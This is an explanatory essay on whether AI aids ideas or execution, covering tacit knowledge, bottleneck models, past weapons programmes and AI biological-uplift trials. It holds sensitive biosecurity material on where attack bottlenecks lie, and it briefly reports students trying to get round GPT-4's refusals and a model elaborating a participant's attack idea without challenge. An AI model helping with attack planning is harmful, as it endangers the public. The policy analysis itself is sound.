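# Whether AI helps more with ideas or with execution, in misuse, research and agent evaluations

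## What counts as an idea, as execution and as a bottleneck

AI systems can suggest what to do in a project, and they can help carry it out, either by guiding a person or by doing the work themselves. This distinction comes up in debates about misuse, automated research and how to test AI agents, which are AI models that take many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. A project can fail because it lacks a good plan, or because it lacks the skill, time or materials to carry the plan out. How much AI adds to harm or progress depends on which of these is scarce and whether AI supplies it.

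### Ideas and execution

The idea stage is choosing a goal, hypothesis, design or plan. Execution is carrying that plan through to a result, whether by hand at a laboratory bench or by running code. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. It defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. It treats knowledge of the steps and how to combine them as a separate ingredient. For example, an agent booking a flight might plan to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose on cost and travel time. To execute that plan, it looks up one fact after another and combines each with what it has already found. The idea stage is somewhat broader than planning in this sense, because it includes deciding that the trip is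 worth making.

Whether a decision counts as an idea or as execution depends on how the project is defined. Someone repairing a washing machine may take it apart, find that the manufacturer sold two versions of the pump, and have to choose one from an online catalogue. A chatbot could help with that choice, which is part of execution if the project is the repair, but part of the idea stage if the project is to buy the right pump. Long projects contain many small decisions like this, so a tool that only gives advice can still help with execution. A study therefore has to state where its task begins before readers can tell which kind of help it measured.

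Execution also includes different kinds of work. Some of it happens on a computer, such as writing code or analysing data. Some is physical work that people or robots do. The rest is getting resources or permission from other people, such as money, a delivery, a signature or access to a building. One job can involve all three. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. Fetching the data is computer work, but it may also require permission if the data belong to another department.

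Tests of AI agents tend to cover computer work best. The research organisation METR rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the same tasks take a person. Ord (2025) points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's tasks could be scored automatically, involved no interaction with other agents and had lax resource limits. A high score on these tasks is good evidence that an agent can do software work, but much weaker evidence that it can do work that depends on a supplier or colleague agreeing to something.

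### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach in words. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes the three usual kinds. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgment that someone could write down but rarely does, or that is in a source few people would find. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical, such as the feel for how far to tighten a plastic nut before it cracks. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across a team whose members coordinate their expertise, so no single member could pass it all on.

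In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Collins uses a related division of tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective. Relational tacit knowledge is close to the weak kind. It is tacit "for no deep reason": an expert is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the learner needs to hear. Collective tacit knowledge goes deeper than a team's know-how because it rests on a shared social life. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine could take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgment of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable. Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to do so for collective knowledge.

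These kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together, and Collins notes that they feel alike to the learner, who in each case needs contact with someone who already has the knowledge. That makes it hard to predict how much of a skill a chatbot could convey. A chatbot could most plausibly convey the weak kind, since it can be written down. Well before chatbots, Revill and Jefferson (2014) argued in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* that information and communications technology had already reduced parts of tacit knowledge. The kind of tacit knowledge also doesn't determine how long it takes to learn. Jia and colleagues estimate that a supervised beginner learns basic manual techniques in days, but that learning to diagnose failures that no document covers takes years. Jia and colleagues and *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* disagree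 about how much tacit knowledge protects against misuse.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they would have, usually the internet. The word's definition varies. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute reserves it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which doesn't involve human performance.

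Even with a fixed definition, the size of the uplift depends on the comparison group. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) describes the usual design, in which one group has AI tools and a control group has only basic internet access. But search engines now return AI-written text, and control participants may use a chatbot at home. Both would tend to help the control group and so make the measured uplift too small.

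AI can increase what a person knows without increasing what they can do. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, use "real uplift" for the case where AI raises an untrained person's practical skill enough to perform a complex technical task competently. They contrast it with knowledge-based uplift, such as a better written plan. Advice that looks sound in writing can fail immediately in the laboratory. When they tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio, it often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that AI may help novices far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A 2025 trial with 153 novices tested the physical work directly.

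### The chain model

A bottleneck is the stage whose improvement would raise the chance or the speed of the final result most. For the chance of success, the simplest way to find it is to treat the project as a chain in which every stage must succeed. If stage i succeeds with probability p_i, then

P = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

A stage's chance of success cannot exceed 1, so improving stage i can multiply P by at most 1/p_i. The following chances for an amateur repairing the washing machine are invented for illustration.

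| Stage | Chance of success | Largest possible gain (1/p_i) | Overall chance if this stage were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the fault | 0.9 | 1.11 times | 0.060 |
| Get the right part | 0.5 | 2 times | 0.108 |
| Fit the part | 0.2 | 5 times | 0.270 |
| Reassemble without leaks | 0.6 | 1.67 times | 0.090 |

The overall chance of repairing the machine is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.054. A chatbot that diagnosed every fault correctly would raise that only to 0.06, so the machine would still stay broken 94% of the time. Doubling the chance of fitting the part, from 0.2 to 0.4, would raise the overall chance to 0.108.

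Economists call a similar structure the O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In biosecurity, the paper *Who Should We Fear More* uses a chain of independent steps to analyze who might cause a biological release. The hardest step limits an actor the most when the steps differ in difficulty. If fewer steps are necessary, less capable actors, who are far more numerous, can quickly become the more likely source.

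In the Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, ten laboratory employees with no bench experience attempted a common, harmless biology exercise over three days. Five used a chatbot and the internet, and five used the internet alone. On the first attempt, four of the five people without AI passed day one, one of those four passed day two, and that person also passed day three. With AI, all five passed day one, three passed day two, and those three also passed day three. Day two was the bottleneck in both groups, and most of the difference between them arose there. With five people in each group, the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers drew no statistical conclusion from it. They recommend splitting future tasks into segments that participants can attempt even after failing an earlier one, because that shows where people get stuck.

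### Retries

Few people give up after one failure. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.2, five tries give a chance of 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67. In the washing-machine example, five tries at fitting the part would raise the overall chance of success from 0.054 to about 0.18, with no improvement in skill.

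That calculation assumes that the repairer can tell when an attempt has failed, has the resources for another and has not broken the machine. If the repairer could test the result only at the end and had to redo every stage after each failure, success would take about 18.5 complete runs on average, or 74 stage attempts. Checking each stage and repeating only the one that failed reduces the average to about ten stage attempts, but checks also take time. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, a person checks only the last step of a run of AI work. They construct a case where this is the cheapest arrangement even though the AI succeeds at one of the middle steps only 30% of the time.

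Retries also help less when the same obstacle stops every try. An average success rate of 0.2 could mean that the AI has a one-in-five chance on every task, or that it always succeeds on one task in five and always fails on the rest. Retrying helps only in the first case. METR's data fall between the two. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that repeated runs by the same AI on the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% under a standard model that treats runs as independent.

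### When the stages are not independent

The product is exact if each p_i is the chance of passing a stage among those who passed every earlier one, as in the Los Alamos figures. But evaluators often have scores from component tasks instead, each of which tests one step by itself. Multiplying those scores assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at another.

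Assuming that stages are independent can make the estimate of overall success too low. Suppose half of all teams are skilled and pass each of two stages with probability 0.9, while the other half pass each with probability 0.1. The average pass rate across all teams is 0.5 at each stage, and multiplying the two averages gives an overall rate of 0.25. The true rate is 0.41, because the same teams tend to pass both stages.

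With AI agents, the worry is more often about execution. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, concludes that agents that are competent at single steps do not reliably succeed at the whole task. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models both the plan and the facts, so that the models only had to execute the plan by looking up numbers and keeping a running total. If a model had a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would have an even chance of completing about 69 steps without error. Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in their main comparison, was near-perfect on the first step, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 steps. This was partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes in the conversation. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

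It is less clear how much this matters for longer, more realistic tasks. Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that this kind of steady decline was the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, while the others showed a threshold or cliff. But Ord has since concluded from METR's data that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such data cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. In Zhao's experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the opening steps, which were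 the same in the short and long versions. A component score may therefore overstate how well an agent will do the same step in a longer task.

### Speed

Speed follows a different formula. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, gives the overall speed-up when a fraction f of the total time becomes s times faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a research project takes 50 working days, 20 of them at a computer (f = 0.4). If the computer work becomes ten times faster (s = 10), it takes two days and the whole project takes 32, a speed-up of 1.56. Even instant computer work would leave 30 days, a speed-up of 1.67. Amdahl's law assumes that the stages follow one another and that the amount of work stays fixed. If ideas become easier to generate and people start more projects as a result, queues for the laboratory can grow, which the formula leaves out.

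A project's bottleneck for speed can differ from its bottleneck for success. For example, a permit that always arrives but takes three months doesn't affect the chance of success, but it may take up most of the schedule.

When one bottleneck is removed, another stage becomes the bottleneck. Once the amateur can fit the part every time, the overall chance is 0.27, and getting the right part becomes the stage with the most to gain. Perfecting it would now add 27 percentage points, compared with about five before. In the research project, suppose the remaining 30 days consist of 25 days of bench work and five days of waiting for approval. Doubling the speed of the computer work again saves one day. If robots then make the bench work five times faster, the project takes 11 days, and the wait for approval, once a tenth of the schedule, is about 45% of it.

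## Past weapons programmes and the dispute over tacit knowledge

Several historians and sociologists of weapons programmes hold that a lack of know-how has been a greater barrier to building weapons than a lack of information. The idea came from Collins's studies of peaceful laboratories, where skilled physicists could not repeat one another's work. If know-how is still the greater barrier, a chatbot that can recite the published literature may add little to the danger.

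### Lasers and sapphire

In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. He found that the builders could not make it work from written instructions until they had contact with people who had already succeeded.

Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, described a failure that lasted much longer. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire has a very high quality factor, or Q, meaning that a crystal of it keeps vibrating for a long time after a push. Physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors. The Moscow team measured values of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature, and laboratories at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this. Nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷ until the summer of 1999, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian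 results.

To measure Q, physicists hang a small crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum, make it vibrate and time how long the vibration takes to die away. Any energy that leaks into the thread or the clamp lowers the measured Q below the crystal's true value. The Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. The group then tried twenty different suspensions on a crystal he had left behind, before he told them that the crystal was poor. In June 1999, after another week working with him, they finally measured a Q above 10⁸.

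The best-known detail of the story is that the visitor greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Nature editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) presents this as the solution to the mystery. But the trick can be written down in one sentence, and the Moscow team's book had already mentioned a fatty film. The leader of the Glasgow group told Collins that they had learned patience most of all. They used to accept a value after a morning of similar readings, while their visitor would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts. The visits also convinced them that the Russian results were real, months before they could reproduce them, so they kept trying.

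### Nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense become uninvented, because the designers' tacit knowledge would be lost and later builders would have to repeat something like the original invention.

Part of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence is how long it took other countries to copy the American bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper article on the same research, recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945. Stalin gave the work top priority, but Soviet physicists took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Some of that time went on producing plutonium in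 a country devastated by war, so missing know-how does not explain the whole delay. Britain's case is in some ways stronger evidence, because several British scientists had worked on the American bomb and Britain's copy still took longer than the original. Those few scientists could not bring back everything that a laboratory of several thousand people had learned.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude nuclear device reasonably quickly. They did not claim that the need for know-how makes nuclear weapons impossible to obtain.

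In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in the United States tested the idea stage of a nuclear programme almost in isolation. It asked three physicists who knew nothing about weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes this "Nth Country Experiment". The physicists produced a design but were not asked to build it. Their success therefore fits with MacKenzie and Spinardi's view, which concerns the engineering that comes after the design.

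### Biological programmes

The fullest case that know-how is a barrier to biological weapons comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University who interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argued that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee success. Her 2014 book of the same name compares five programmes, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and gives figures showing how little their spending achieved.

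| Programme | Duration | Estimated cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | $35 billion | Weapons based on long-known agents; work on engineered ones stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal that did not satisfy the military |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination |
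| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | $10 million | Failure at every stage |

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts much of the blame on organisation. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so specialists from different fields have to solve problems together, but secrecy keeps them apart. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a 2016 discussion of the book by Eden, Egert and colleagues, describes how Soviet rigidity and secrecy led staff to fake results, while the American programme suffered from low priority and repeated reorganisation. Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

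Covert programmes also tend to choose staff for loyalty. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says in a podcast interview (Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*) that Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones and that a dentist ran one of South Africa's facilities. Even leading virologists at a new Soviet institute took about five years to learn weapons work, with experienced weapons scientists to train them. Veterans of the American programme told her that they had started from nothing and needed about two decades.

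### The argument that AI adds little

Applied to AI, this history supports an argument with three premises:

1. Making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge.
2. Tacit knowledge passes mainly through personal contact and practice.
3. AI gives people only text.
4. Therefore AI adds little to what they can do.

All three premises are weaker than they look, though some replies to them are weak too.

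### How much tacit knowledge the work needs

SecureBio's October 2026 essay accepts that some tacit knowledge is a real barrier, but objects to treating all of it as one. Jia and colleagues arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
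| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems. They add that training material is easy to find and many procedures tolerate mistakes.

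The numbers show that ordinary people can learn basic laboratory work. They are weaker evidence about someone working alone and in secret, because most students learn with teachers, working equipment and classmates who can spot a mistake. The argument also depends heavily on basic skills being enough, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviews suggest they are not. When she asked former weapons scientists whether a terrorist group could make a weapon, they first said it would be easy. But when she asked them to go through the stages one by one, they kept adding things the group would have to know, and concluded that it was not so simple.

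Brent and McKelvey challenge the premise differently in a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), which summarises their argument, they divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that AI models could put the guidance for each into words. If so, "tacit" describes what experts have not yet explained, and the barrier shrinks as models get better at explaining. This argument works well for details that an expert forgot to mention, but less well for the patience that the Glasgow physicists learned, because a written instruction to be patient doesn't tell the reader how patient to be.

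### Whether people need a teacher

Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned from online sources and solved unexpected problems by himself. They argue that his work was more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would reply that chemicals are more stable than living organisms, so skill with one is weak evidence of skill with the other. The case still shows that a determined person can sometimes replace a teacher with text and practice. The bomber did not need AI to do this, so the case leaves open how much AI would have added.

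In a milder example from Collins's work, an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the Moscow sapphire measurements independently. Personal contact may be the quickest way to acquire a skill, but not the only one. Mackenzie and Spinardi similarly write that even an experienced scientist may need either face-to-face instruction or a long period of trial and error. On this view, the barrier is partly the time needed for trial and error, and anything that shortens that time lowers the barrier.

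Contact with experts does not guarantee success either. In the podcast interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Belgian researcher who spent a year in a New York laboratory learning one routine step. He mastered it there but could not repeat it at home, perhaps because the water was different.

Tacit knowledge can also become less tacit over time. Collins lists several ways: people talk to one another, scientists come to understand why a habit matters, and manufacturers package a difficult procedure so that the user no longer needs the skill. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has sped this up. The *Nature* editorial mentions a journal that publishes videos of laboratory techniques. A background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, suggested that kits and online communities were making the work easier for less skilled people.

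Revill and Jefferson argue that analysts who neglect tacit knowledge get a distorted picture of the threat, and they do not conclude that the barrier has gone. Neglect of tacit knowledge was common. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, found that six influential reports on synthetic biology and biosecurity never used the term. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also doubts that kits remove the need for skill. She says that scientists who have trouble with a kit ask colleagues online and often find that another laboratory's fix does not work in their own.

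### Whether AI gives only text

Current models can look at photographs and video, listen to speech and control equipment, so the premise that AI gives only text is out of date. These abilities do not make them good teachers, as the imaginary red button at Los Alamos showed, but researchers can now test whether a model can judge a procedure by watching it.

Unlike a scientific paper, a chatbot can be asked questions. This could help where an expert has left out something important and the learner does not know what to ask, a problem that Collins calls mismatched salience. The Moscow team's book included a diagram of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic. If the reader described a failing set-up to a chatbot, it might reply that the thread was too long. A chatbot would help less with a detail that nobody had recorded, or with the feel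 for how much grease is enough.

When her interviewer suggested an automated laboratory assistant that could check by sight whether cells were healthy, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could capture that kind of tacit knowledge. She thought a person would always have to be involved somewhere. Her stronger point was that the researchers who got a drug-design model to list tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules had made none of them and did not know which ones anyone could make.

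Even if the premises are true, AI could still help, because text can make practice more productive without replacing it. Collins himself proposed that scientists publish how many attempts an experiment took, so that others would know how long to persist. But AI might add little even if the premises are false, because a search engine already supplies the same advice.

### The case from failed programmes

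The defenders' best reply holds even if AI is not limited to text. The Soviet and American programmes had trained staff, money and equipment, and still fell short of their aims. If they had mainly lacked better information, they should have achieved more with those resources. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives a similar example from nuclear weapons. Libya acquired centrifuges for enriching uranium, but inspectors later found them still in their crates because nobody there knew how to use them. She expects AI to follow the same pattern, because a new tool solves one problem and creates others, and a novice cannot tell whether a failure comes from the tool or from their own mistake. She does not rule out that AI could help, but wants analysts to ask who is using it and how much it improves their chances.

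This narrows the dispute with SecureBio to whether an attacker needs to be able to diagnose unfamiliar failures, a skill both sides agree takes years to learn. The answer depends partly on the attacker's goal. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a weapon as working only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered. A group content with less would face fewer of the obstacles she describes.

AI could also matter where weapons work depends on teamwork. Organised groups can pool skills, but they have to share knowledge while hiding what they are doing. A smaller group might avoid part of that problem if a model could do the work of some missing colleagues, but not if it could only give advice that the group cannot judge.

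### What the historical record cannot settle

Five programmes are too few to separate the causes of failure. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework has about eight factors, including management, secrecy, political support and foreign help, and several of them usually went wrong at once. In the roundtable, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery wondered how the Soviet programme produced anything useful with so many problems, and concluded that it was a poor test of whether genetic engineering could lead to new weapons. He also wanted a table comparing every case on every factor, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that this might oversimplify how the factors interact.

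The outcomes are also open to dispute. Jacques Hymans, another political scientist in the roundtable, points to the accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979. By Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, the Soviet Union was then still years from large-scale testing of the weapon, but Hymans argues that the release might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that this was an accident and that an agent alone is not a weapon. This fits her definition, but someone worried about deaths may care more about Hymans's point. Hymans also notes that South Africa's programme gave its leaders what they mainly wanted, which was poisons for assassination.

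The known cases are not a random sample either, because any programme that stayed secret is missing, whether it succeeded or failed. The Norwegian bomber is a famous example because his bomb worked. The number of attempts is also a poor guide to difficulty, because most violent groups have easier options. Philip Egert, a third reviewer, observes that explosives give a terrorist group quicker and more certain results. Beliefs about difficulty also affect who tries. Egert cites al-Qaeda's deputy leader, who wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy the weapons were to make.

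All five programmes ended before chatbots existed. Their records show how teams fared with documents, equipment and varying amounts of expert help, but none of the teams could describe a failed experiment to an AI model and ask what to try next.

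## Biological uplift studies done on paper and on screen

Since 2023, researchers have directly tested whether AI helps people plan biological work, including attacks. In a typical study, one group has AI and a control group has only the internet. Both groups write plans or answer questions, and experts score the text or researchers check it against an answer key. Because nobody handles a sample, these studies are safer and easier to run than laboratory trials, but they measure only the idea stage and any computer work in the tasks, not laboratory work.

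### The 2024 studies

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe a red-team exercise at RAND, in which researchers played attackers. Twelve teams of three had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI model from summer 2023. Eight experts in biology or security scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get 3 instead of the 5 an ordinary average would give, so good logistics could not make up for hopeless biology.

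Plans written with AI were not significantly better or worse than those written without it. But only four teams worked without AI, so the exercise could easily have missed a real difference. Mouton and colleagues thought differences in team members' skills and backgrounds probably affected the scores much more than access to AI did.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger test, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4. Everyone did five short written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

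The study cannot show whether experts gained more than students because using AI well takes knowledge or because the two groups had different models. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and lost time trying to get round its refusals.

In OpenAI's study, choosing an idea was the only stage at which more than a handful of people scored 9 or 10 for accuracy. OpenAI also found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, and concluded that access to a laboratory and relevant expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck. Walsh (2024) argued that both experiments had such serious limitations that they were more useful for designing better studies than for settling the question.

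### Novices with newer models

Two years later, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a much clearer effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people without a science background answered short questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did a single longer computer task, either with or without AI. Those with AI could use several models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

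After statistical adjustment, AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This is a ratio of odds, p/(1 − p), so it is larger than the ratio of the two percentages, about 3.5.

Four of the task sets had expert scores, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology, novices scored 0.051 with the internet alone and 0.277 with AI, while experts scored 0.222. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which experts scored 0.325 and novices with AI scored 0.253. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time. Extra time is unlikely to explain most of the novices'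 lead, though, because novices without AI did far worse than the experts.

AI gave no advantage on one of the eight task sets, a long virology design problem, where novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. The researchers had given everyone the main published paper on the problem, and they suspect this meant participants had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of AI's benefit on the other tasks may have come from finding and sorting published knowledge. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help.

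### Why the models did better without the novices

On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices using AI. It scored 0.492 on the molecular biology test, compared with the novices' 0.253, and 0.605 on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, compared with their 0.422. A novice who copied the best model's answer to every question would have outscored the average participant.

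Some of this gap comes from hindsight, since the novices could not know in advance which model would score highest. The rest suggests poor elicitation, in that the novices lacked the skill to get the best performance from the models. About 83% of the novices with AI tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Checking is sensible, but someone who cannot judge an answer may reject a correct one. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

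The same people might therefore gain more from the same models than this study measured if they had some training, or software that queried the models for them. Testing only untrained users could underestimate what a more skilful user would achieve, and testing only the model could overestimate what a novice would get from it. Overestimating novices matters more for physical work, because a novice can succeed in a written test by copying the model's answer but at the bench still has to carry it out.

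The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, on which novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. The researchers thought this suggested that back-and-forth with a model helps on more open-ended questions. However, leaked answers may have contributed to the novices' higher score, because a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early.

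### Trials with trained biologists

AI developers also run planning trials on their own models. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than an internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors, any one of which would make the whole plan fail.

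Anthropic describes a later trial in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's abilities and risks. Biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published virology procedure. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical errors.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical errors, out of 18 |
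|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. The best protocol had two critical errors, and ten of the twelve had at least four. The older Opus 4.5 may look better than Opus 4.6 because its users could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. The model working alone did at least as well as the typical biologist using it, so people added little on this task too.

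In a separate trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a new kind of catastrophic attack. Graders judged no plan to be both highly improved by the model and likely to succeed. In several cases, the model developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it.

Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did better than the previous model but had similar weaknesses. Anthropic tested it with five teams, each made up of a biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. All five teams chose the same general type of biological agent, and every plan had critical gaps. In a small chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet.

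The most impressive result came from a defensive exercise in which pairs of one biologist and one AI expert designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. The teams finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Every team had the model, so the exercise did not measure the time saved. When Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, specialists did slightly better, although graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs.

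Experts who tested these models found them good at collecting and combining published knowledge but poor at original ideas. The models tended to propose needlessly complicated designs and to present guesses as confidently as established facts. With Mythos 5.1, participants kept getting the same design however they phrased their questions. Within the idea stage, AI helped more with filling in a plan than with choosing a good one. Experts who guided the models did produce largely feasible scenarios, but this is limited evidence of uplift because Anthropic says experts can already work out credible routes to catastrophic harm themselves.

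### What a plan score measures

A protocol can score well and still be certain to fail. The best protocols in the Mythos Preview trial avoided 16 of the 18 critical errors, a score of 89%, but either of the remaining two would have ruined the procedure. The biologists averaged 4.3 errors, so they passed about 76% of the checks. If the checks were independent, the chance of passing all 18 would be 0.76¹⁸, or about 0.7%. Anthropic said in the system card that it would treat an average below 1.8 errors as notable. An average of 1.8 is a 90% pass rate, and on the same assumption only about 15% of protocols would have no critical errors. In practice, errors probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so more protocols would be free of errors than these figures suggest.

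Anthropic warns that the procedure in this trial is difficult even for experts with a perfect protocol. It also could not test the designs people produced with Mythos 5, so the scores show only whether the graders expected a plan to work.

Graders can rate a model's work too high or too low. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview agreed that it helped most where the user knew least, but one of them cautioned that people may fail to notice errors outside their own field. Anthropic similarly found that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught its errors more often. Anthropic also plans to drop a test of DNA design, partly because the automated scoring could pass designs that would not work and reject some that might.

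Scores can also depend on how long the answers are. GPT-4 users in OpenAI's study gave more complete answers, but OpenAI could not tell whether they had found more information or only written more of it down. On a long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, while the older Mythos Preview scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps the marking scheme gave credit for, and did not think the newer model was less capable.

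A low score does not prove that a plan would fail either. Participants in these trials cannot change a plan after they hand it in, whereas people in a laboratory can notice that something has gone wrong and revise the plan, if they have the time and skill to find the cause.

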